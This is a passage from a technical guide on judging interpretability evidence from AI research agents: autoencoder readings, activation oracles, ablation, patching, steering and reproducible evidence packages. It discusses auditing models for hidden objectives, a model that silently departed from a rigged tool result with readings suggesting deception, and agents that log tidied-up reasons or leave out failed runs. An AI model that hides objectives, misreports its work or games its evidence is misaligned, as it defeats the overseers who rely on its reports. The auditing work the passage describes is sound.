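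Longer training does not reliably reduce claims that the source doesn't support. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They attribute this to a reward that favours any text that helps to rebuild the activation, true or not. Rewarding the verbalizer for narrowing down the whole range of activations that fit its text, instead of a single best guess, reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports fewer false claims after changes to the method. On its tests, which resemble audits, every score improved early in training, but some fell as training continued.

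Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test whether an autoencoder's own reconstructor could help judge which ones to believe. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the idea on 40 conversations. For each one, the reconstructor scored the verbalizer's explanation against explanations of eight other conversations, and the correct explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in the explanation, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

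Denamganaï's paper is a single-author draft about one autoencoder, and its comparison assumes that the verbalizer's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found many claims unsupported, so some of the "true" versions were probably false as well, which would push the result towards 50%. Still, the reconstructor could compare each version with the real activation, which no human reviewer can do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises similar doubts about the reconstruction criterion and about what happens when others rely on the output. A good reconstruction score may show that a text belongs to one activation rather than another, but it gives a reviewer very little reason to believe any particular sentence in the text.

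### How confident is the oracle?

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if its confidence showed when to trust it. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle that names the word must therefore have got it from the activations, and anyone can check whether the answer is right. The study covered four oracles and 20 words, with 6,000 questions for each method of measuring confidence.

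Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One wrote "100" on almost every question, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was between 56 and 78 points.

Asking an oracle the same question 20 times, with some randomness in its answers, and taking the share that agreed on the most common one worked much better than using the confidence it wrote. For a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle had written 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. Agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Across the four oracles, a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% to 89% of the time. For written confidence, the range was 40% to 53%.

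The researchers got the best results by scoring each of the 20 candidate words directly instead of using free text. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and the most confident half of the answers was at least 90% correct. Most wrong free-text answers had been generic words such as "secret" or "password", so the oracles had information that their free-text answers left out.

But auditors seldom have such a list because, as Torrielli and colleagues point out, someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what it might be. They also cite a study by Jakkli and colleagues, which found that about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. An agent that uses an oracle should at least ask each question many times, report how often the answers agree, and never report the oracle's estimate of its own confidence. High agreement may be weaker evidence for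 an answer about motives than for one about secret words.

### What a reader can fail to see

Repeated questioning cannot catch an error that the reader makes every time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found such errors where they seemed least likely. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They trained oracles on activations from these copies and expected the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to specialize in it.

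Oracles were worst at naming a hidden word when they had been trained on a model that hid the same word. On models trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the exact hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word did so 35% of the time. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

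A simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's internal activations, so the information was still there. When the researchers removed the extra trained weights from some of the oracle's middle layers, the right word became more likely again. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept that is present in every training example but never relevant to the answer.

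The experiment covers one model, five words and an artificial type of secret. For models trained to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. Even so, it suggests that an agent's report that "the oracle found no sign of a hidden objective" is very weak evidence, particularly if the agent trained the oracle on the suspect model. To make the negative result meaningful, the agent has to show that the same oracle detects a comparable objective when someone plants one. A successful test on some other planted concept isn't enough, since these oracles could still name other words while missing their own.

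### Making a reading usable

Readings can still be a starting point for good evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use them to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. Their cases suggest a procedure that a reviewer can require an agent to follow.

The agent first extracts one factual statement from the reading. It looks for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens or repeated samples and drops the unsupported specifics. Agreement helps it to decide what to test first but doesn't replace the test. It then treats the statement as a hypothesis, with a predicted result and a rival explanation, as for any other claim. Finally it tests the prediction by a method that doesn't use the reader. The right test depends on what the statement is about:

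| Type of statement | Example | Test without the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains something | The user mentions a trademark | Search the text |
| The activations carry some information | This layer registers the user's language | Train a probe, test it on new prompts and compare it with a randomised network |
| The information affects the output | The model plans to end the line with "rabbit" | Change the input or the activations and compare what the model writes |
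| The behaviour comes from training | The model learned a habit from faulty examples | Search the training data |

Statements about the input are the easiest to check but the least useful. Denamganaï argues that a reader can add information only where the transcript doesn't already answer the question.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases follows nearly all of these steps. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model switched to Russian, and the readings mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The claim drawn from the readings is that the model had already inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. If "vodka" triggered the switch instead, replacing the word should bring the answer back to English. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered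 in Russian.

They then suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found some. Readers can accept either result without trusting the autoencoder. Showing that these examples caused the behaviour would take another step, such as training without them.

A second case shows why the agent should test one statement at a time. The model had to solve a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The readings suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. They also contained references to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers traced which sparse autoencoder features had contributed to the output, and found features for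 "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the problem. This supports the account of where 491 came from but doesn't test whether the model was being deceptive, which remained an interpretation of the readings.

Some tests rely on part of the method they are meant to check. In another experiment, the readings suggested that the model had chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet. The researchers edited the reading to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering direction came from the reconstructor, which is half of the autoencoder being tested. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely.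 The researchers acknowledged this second problem, and in a later experiment they changed only "reward" to "penalty" in readings about which numbers would earn a reward. The model shifted from even numbers to odd ones, but the direction still came from the reconstructor. A stricter check would copy in the activation from a run in which the model was about to rhyme with something else, which requires no part of the autoencoder.

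Some statements can't be tested directly from outside the model, such as that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect this suspicion and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. The readings indicated suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. They use the measure to compare conditions and warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

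If an agent fixes the conditions and the predicted direction in advance, it can submit this kind of comparison as evidence that the reader responds to the right thing, but it can't submit a single reading as evidence that the model had the thought on a particular occasion. If the agent can't name a test result that would count against a statement, it should list the statement as a lead for further work, not as a finding.

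## Ablation, patching and steering experiments as evidence

A label can perfectly predict when a feature fires without showing what the feature does to the model's output. To find that out, an agent has to change the activations and measure how the output changes. Researchers mostly do this by ablation, activation patching or steering, which are all at the interventional level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. A person can rerun any of these experiments with a short script, as long as the agent discloses the choices it made.

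### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation compares the output with and without a component. The agent runs the model on a prompt and records some metric M. It then repeats the run with the component's activations replaced by a neutral value, and subtracts:

effect of ablation = M(normal run) − M(ablated run)

A common metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus that of a wrong one. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For example, ablating head 7.5, the invented head that carries a document's currency forward, might reduce the logit difference between "€" and "$" on a euro invoice from 3.0 to 0.5, an effect of 2.5. The odds of "€" over "$" would fall from about 20 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

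The agent could have chosen a different neutral value. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its activations on some other text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero is an arbitrary point for a network and can push it far outside its usual range. The other two methods stay closer to that range and remove only the information that varies between the texts. If head 7.5 also carries the information that some currency symbol comes next on every invoice, zero ablation removes that information, while mean ablation over invoices preserves it.

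To rerun an ablation, a person needs the prompts, the list of components, the token positions at which the agent replaced their activations, and the replacement values. For mean ablation, the person also needs the texts used to compute the average. Miller and colleagues found that the score of one well-known circuit kept rising as they averaged over more texts.

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts, which researchers call clean and corrupted. For head 7.5, the clean prompt could be a euro invoice and the corrupted prompt the same invoice in dollars. The agent saves the head's output on the clean prompt, then runs the corrupted prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. The result is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

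restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 2.0 after patching, the restored share is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75.

The agent's main choice here is the corrupted prompt. If the dollar invoice also had an American address, the head might carry information about the country instead of the currency, and the share would still be 0.75. A second corrupted prompt, with dollar amounts and a German address, would distinguish between the two explanations.

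The corrupted prompt also sets the denominator. Barez and colleagues warn that the denominator can be close to zero, which can push the share far above 1 or below 0. If the agent had picked a corrupted prompt with a logit difference of 2.8, a patched value of 3.2 would have given a share of 2.0, although the patch moved the output by only 0.4. The agent should therefore provide the three raw values for every pair, along with the prompts, the layer, the head and the token positions.

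Mistakes about token positions are easy to make. CausalGym is a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts inside language models. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found an error in its released code that nobody could have found from the published scores alone. The code swapped the token positions of the two prompts, which mattered on 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, several simple methods scored nearly as well as patching the whole activation.

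Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. The earlier refusal claim predicted what happens when someone removes v. Steering complements that test by adding v to see whether the model starts refusing harmless requests.

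To rerun a steering experiment, a person needs the numerical values of the steering vector v, the layer, the token positions, the strength α, and the rule for scoring the answers. They also need to know whether the agent rescaled v, because a strength of 8 with a vector of length 1 has the same effect as a strength of 1 with a vector of length 8 in the same direction. An agent can easily try twenty strengths and report only the most impressive result, so it should disclose every strength it tried.

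### Comparisons that must come with the result

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so the agent has to compare its result with the effect of removing a random part of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five open models. For each circuit they drew a random set with the same number and types of components from the rest of the network, and counted only the extra loss:

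necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is 0.80 normally, 0.70 without the random set and 0.30 without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) clearly beat the random sets on five of the six tasks.

A random set is a fairly weak control, since most of its members may do nothing for the task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a stronger one. The researchers ablated the 20 connections their method ranked highest. They then compared the damage with that from ablating 100 other sets of 20 drawn from ranks 21 to 200, and from ablating blocks of 20 neighbouring ranks in the same range. No alternative did as much damage in any model. The equivalent control for steering is to add several random directions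 of the same length at the same strengths.

Steering results also need a dose-response curve, which shows the effect at a range of steering strengths. The numbers below are invented and concern harmless requests.

| Strength α | Refused, with v | Refused, with a random direction | Readable answers, with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
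| 8 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

An agent that reported only the last row would be reporting the largest effect but the worst evidence, because at that strength the model mostly produces broken text, which the classifier counts as refusal, and a random direction has nearly as large an effect. The middle rows support the claim, because refusals rise steadily with v while the random direction has almost no effect and the text stays readable.

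The agent also has to measure effects on unrelated behaviour. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for circuits found with EAP-IG, a fast approximation to patching every connection, and 5.4 points for circuits found with another method. The circuits shared most of their MLP blocks, which the model seems to need for everything. So a circuit can beat a random set of equal size and still reveal little about the task.

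Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but inconsistent across examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. An agent therefore most needs to show that its circuits are specific if it works with whole blocks, and that they are consistent if it works with neurons.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) combines the intended damage and the side effects of removing a circuit in one score, called "net". This is the effect on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average harm to the other tasks. Improvements on other tasks count as zero, so they can't cancel out harm elsewhere. If removal has an effect of 0.9 on the target task and of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 on four others, the average harm is 0.2 and the net score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The score depends on which other tasks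 the agent chose, so a reviewer should add one or two of her own.

The agent should test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It ablates the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, and ablates everything else to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. The two results can differ widely. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), attention heads chosen by one method in a Llama model gave high accuracy when all the other heads were set to zero. But removing the chosen heads from the full model did much less damage than removing the comparison circuit's heads. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the rest had removed heads that interfered with the task.

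According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Reviewers should therefore closely check any agent's report of a circuit with only a few attention heads and perfect scores on every measure.

### When another component takes over

A component may contribute to a model's behavior even if ablating it changes nothing, because other components can make up for its absence. McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they knocked out one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its contribution and partly compensated.

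*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour for individual attention heads across a million tokens of ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, the model partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output. An agent that judges a component's importance by a threshold on this change could easily miss such heads.

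The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that performs indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model has to predict "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit and found a group of "name mover" heads that copies the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, a group of backup heads started to do the same job.

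Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this distorts a ranking. When they patched each group separately, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14, so an agent that ranked the groups by effect would have put them in the wrong order. They repeated the measurement while holding some components downstream of the patch at their original values, so they couldn't compensate. The primary heads then had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

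*Slaying the Hydra* explains the logic with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Comparing what happens with and without Suzy's throw suggests that it made no difference. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, the bottle breaks only if she throws.

Researchers seldom know in advance which components will compensate, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of what to hold fixed. An agent can do a simpler version by holding all the later heads fixed and reporting the result next to the ordinary one. A reader needs both, because the result with later heads fixed is better evidence of what the component contributes in normal use. The ordinary result is more relevant to someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour by removing the component, since the backups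 can still compensate.

### A direction that outperforms the whole layer

To show that one direction within a component carries a concept, an agent can patch along that direction alone, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Many researchers find the direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a candidate direction until patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can produce a direction that changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

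They illustrate the problem with a small network. It takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it always equals x. The first hidden value has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5. Patching only the first value from the second run into the first has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching only the second has no effect either, because it is zero in both runs. But suppose an agent patches along the diagonal between these two values. The runs differ along this diagonal because their first values differ, and the patch spreads the change equally over both values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 =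 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input perfectly, but it did so by setting the second value to 2, which the network never does itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer's hidden activations have no effect on anything later in the network. When they removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, patching along it reduced the preference by 13.5%.

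The result was very different for a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The same removal reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and other experiments supported the view that the model really uses this direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues disputed the "illusion" label in 2024, replying that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small network, describing the hidden values with different axes would make the "illusory" direction the real carrier of the signal. They argue that this is much harder to justify in a language model, where the new axes would have to mix separate components. A reviewer can ask whether the whole layer has the effect that the agent claims for part of it without settling this dispute over when to call a pathway unused.

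Tanyel and Ayvaz show that learned directions often fail this comparison, and explain why. The effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the other parts moves the output the opposite way. A training objective that rewards a larger effect will favor such a part.

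In one example, a small model reads a film review, and the learned direction lies in the last activation before the output. Patching that whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input, but patching only the learned direction moved the answer about three times as far. The direction had been trained to maximise the patch's effect. Training it instead to match the effect of changing the input, with the rest of the method unchanged, brought its effect close to that of the whole activation across fourteen models.

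Patching a learned direction inside the network can have an effect where patching the whole activation has almost none. At one word in the same review, patching the whole activation moved the answer by about 0.1 of the effect of changing the input, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86. The learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 when the researchers stopped later attention heads from changing which tokens they attended to, so most of it came from making those heads attend to a word they would otherwise have largely ignored.

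Tanyel and Ayvaz want researchers to report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside any learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, the excess comes from the training objective and isn't extra evidence about the model. If patching the whole activation has no measurable effect, the learned effect doesn't show that the model uses that location. The check takes at most five model runs per pair of prompts, so it is reasonable to expect agents to include it.

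That check would not have caught the problem in the small network above, where patching the diagonal and patching everything both give exactly 5. The agent also has to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch again, as Makelov and colleagues did. In the small network, this leaves only the second hidden value, and patching it has no effect.

### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

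Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's logit difference remains. The circuit for the two-name task originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into any such score, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them. Each of the seven earlier studies they surveyed used a different combination.

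They then varied the ablation method while keeping the circuit the same. Ablating connections instead of components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they ablated only at the positions that the circuit's discoverers had specified. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every position. They point out that if the discoverers had started from some of these variants, they would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have included different connections.

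A circuit's score also depends on whether the agent averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2.0 and 1.5. The circuit's average is 1.75 and the model's is 2.25, so the circuit recovers 78%. If the agent instead calculates a percentage for each prompt first, it gets 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap on the real circuit. They also found scores of tens of thousands of percent on a few individual prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score but match the model on few prompts.

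Miller and colleagues compared zero ablation and resample ablation on tiny networks that researchers had compiled from known programs. One network computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and one of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another text. Positions are the same in every text, so this leaves the information intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Earlier researchers had evaluated three automatic circuit-finding methods, which all used resample ablation, against reference circuits that assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuits assumed resample ablation too, all three methods scored perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task is undefined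 until the ablation method is specified.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. It reports that, in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying. An agent that is trying to get a high score and can choose either method therefore has an incentive to choose patching.

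A circuit's score also depends on the prompts used to discover and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits in GPT-2 on the two-name task. A circuit discovered on the ordinary sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on a version with three people. A circuit discovered on a version with filler text scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, better than the circuit discovered on them.

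The discovery method may affect which components a circuit contains even more than the task does. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the resulting circuits shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, shared 56%. Their main conclusions still held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

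With little extra work, an agent can show how much its own findings depend on the ablation method. It should specify the method in its claim, repeat the test with at least one other method, and report the spread across prompts as well as the average. If a circuit scores 0.87 with one method and 0.40 with another, the result may still be useful, but the agent must limit its claim to the first method and report the second score beside it.

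### Steering that works on average

Steering adds the same direction to every activation, regardless of what the activation already contains. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that steering's effects are unreliable across inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite this work as an example of local success that doesn't generalize. A probe can read a concept very accurately from a direction even when steering along that direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

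An average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose that steering towards refusal raises the log odds of refusing by 2 on 70 requests and lowers them by 1 on 30 others. The average effect is +1.1, so the agent can truthfully report that steering increases refusal. But a developer who used the direction as a safeguard would make the model more likely to comply with those 30 requests. The agent should therefore report the effect on each input, the share of inputs on which the effect was reversed, and whether those inputs have something in common.

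Agents don't always run intervention tests. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) logs all its prompts, metrics and intervention results, but it ranks competing explanations of a feature by seven measures, none of which involves an intervention. A steering test is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking. Like the labelling agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built, this agent can therefore choose an explanation without any evidence about the feature's effect on the output.

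A checker can also test how steering produces its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which freezing the attention patterns during refusal steering lowered its performance by only 8.83%. Refusal steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, and much less by changing which tokens they attend to. If an agent's steering effect vanished when the checker froze attention, the checker would have reason to suspect an unusual pathway, though a single study of refusal can't establish what is normal for other behaviours.

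### Testing a whole explanation at once

The experiments described above each test one component or direction. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing as a way to test a complete explanation of a behaviour. The explanation must specify which parts of the network matter and what information each part passes on. The tester then replaces activations with those from other inputs, making only swaps that shouldn't affect the behaviour if the explanation is right. The explanation passes the test if the behaviour persists.

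Suppose the explanation is that the currency on an invoice's total depends only on head 7.5, which passes on only the currency. The tester runs the model on a euro invoice, but replaces head 7.5's output with its output on a euro rental contract, and the other heads' outputs with their outputs on random invoices in any currency. The model should still write "€". If it doesn't, either head 7.5 also passes on something specific to the invoice, or another head matters.

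This is a harder test than ablation, because the explanation has to predict which changes make no difference. It also avoids problems that its inventors saw in mean ablation. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they objected that mean ablation can take the model outside its normal range in an unprincipled way, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model relies on.

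The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The strict version treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues say it is often intractable and left it out of their own experiments.

Interchange interventions test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by swapping activations between two inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search is a trained version of this, so it has the problem of inflated effects described above. Passing the test also doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits, since the XOR network matched two different algorithms. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whose result Tanyel and Ayvaz summarise, showed that the test becomes vacuous if the mapping between the activations and the algorithm's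 variables can be arbitrarily complicated.

Researchers still measure their explanations against causal scrubbing and fall short of it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* studies models designed to be easy to interpret, yet reports that its circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". It would be unreasonable to demand a full scrub from an agent that studies a large model. A reviewer can instead ask for a short list of swaps that the agent's explanation predicts will change nothing, and then add a few of her own.

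| Type of intervention | Claim it can support | Commonest error | Comparison that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation with a large effect | The model needs this component for the behaviour on these prompts | Treating general damage as the loss of one ability | Ablate random sets of equal size, and measure other tasks |
| Ablation with little effect | The model can do without this component | Concluding that the component normally does nothing | Repeat the ablation with later components held fixed |
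| Patching a whole component | The component carries information that differs between the two prompts | Naming the wrong difference | Use a second corrupted prompt that changes only one thing |
| Patching a learned direction | Changing this direction can change the output | Assuming that the model normally uses the direction | Patch the whole activation, then patch again without the part that can't affect the output |
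| Ablating everything outside a circuit | The circuit is sufficient under the stated ablation method | Treating the score as a property of the circuit alone | Use another ablation method, and ablate the circuit itself |
| Steering | Adding the direction shifts the behaviour at the tested strengths | Generalising from an average at one strength | Report each input across a range of strengths, next to random directions |
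| Causal scrubbing | The explanation correctly predicts which swaps don't matter | Assuming that no other explanation would pass | Run the same test on a rival explanation |

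## Packaging the evidence and rerunning it

A checker can repeat an ablation or steering experiment only if she has everything the agent used to run it, and often she doesn't. Bai and colleagues looked at the public code for a method that erases concepts from language models and found no scripts for two of the experiments in the method's paper, one using probes and one testing resistance to attacks. People wrote that code, but an agent that reports its work the same way will leave similar gaps.

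### What the agent must hand over

An evidence artifact that someone else can rerun has nine parts.

| Part | Contents | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Hypothesis, method and predicted result, saved before the first run, with later changes dated | The agent changed its method or prediction after seeing the results |
| Code | A script for every reported experiment | The report describes an experiment that the agent never ran |
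| Data | Every prompt, including discarded ones, and the rule for choosing them | The result holds only on a convenient subset |
| Model version | The exact version of the target model and of any model used as a judge | The result belongs to a different model |
| Analysis settings | Metric, ablation method, thresholds, and the alternatives tried | The finding depends on one choice among many reasonable ones |
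| Seeds and software | Random seeds and library versions | The script no longer runs, or the result was a lucky draw |
| Full log | Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | The agent left out runs that went badly |
| Walkthrough | The order of the steps and the output to expect from each | A result depends on a step that nobody wrote down |
| Claim links | For each number in the report, the file and command that produced it | A number has no source, or comes from another run |

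A plan is useful as evidence only if nobody can rewrite it afterwards. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ensured this by storing his analysis plan in a version-control system and tagging it before the main experiments began. He also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, and logged every later deviation with its date and whether he had decided on it before or after seeing the affected result. The software that runs an agent can copy the agent's plan to a folder the agent can't edit.

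If the agent has the target model's weights, the numbers set by training, it can easily record the model's version with a fingerprint. This is a short string computed from the weight files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The version of the judge that scores labels or classifies refusals is harder to record, because the judge is often a commercial model that the agent reaches over the internet. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) warns that the behaviour of such models changes between versions without announcement. The agent should therefore log the judge's exact identifier and the date of each call, and save the judge's replies so that a checker can recompute the scores even after the provider withdraws the judge.

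The log has to include failures. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, records every attempted trial, including those that crashed, because losing difficult runs would make a system seem to improve. In the example of head 7.5, a reader would find the 14 dropped prompts in the log. A record can also clear an agent of suspicion. When one agent in Bai and colleagues' study switched to GPT-2 Medium, a human judge marked it down for not explaining the switch, but the code showed that it switched only if the original model failed to load.

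*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent may log a tidied-up reason while acting on a different one, that steps taken outside the monitored software leave no trace, and that agents rarely compare their reports with their logs unprompted. The surrounding software, rather than the agent, should therefore write the log, and a checker should treat any reasons in it as the agent's own account. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, requires its auditor to read only the files in the run's folder, trace every number to the command that produced it, and count missing evidence as failure.

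Fingerprints are useful for these files too. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) describes an industrial research system that links each experimental record to its source files. When the team audited the records, all 34 files matched their archived fingerprints. The system had also withheld five of its 14 candidate claims from its findings.

Claims need links to other claims as well as to data, so that if an assumption turns out to be false, a reader can see which conclusions to reconsider. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want audits to track the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims on which each claim depends. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

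### Why the settings need their own entry

Agents and people are both likely to leave out analysis settings, because a default setting doesn't look like a choice. To measure how much these choices matter, Mahale ran circuit discovery on the two-name task in GPT-2 Small with thousands of combinations of discovery objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, metric, circuit-size threshold, prompt wording and seed, all taken from published implementations. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components are involved.

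Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to a few components in the late layers.

Fixing the seed, which in this study only selected the prompts, reduced the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fixing the metric reduced it by 14 points, to 59%. An agent that reports its seed but not its metric therefore omits the more important setting. Rerunning the analysis with the original settings would not reveal the disagreement, because each combination of settings can reproduce its own circuit.

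The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. Its headline figure depends on how finely the program sorts the statements. When Mahale considered only the layers and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. So discovery finds something real about the model, but an agent that reports "early layers" after trying one metric gives readers little reason to believe it. Once a rerun succeeds, the checker should change the metric before anything else.

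### Three existing designs

No current system produces all nine parts, but three come close in different ways.

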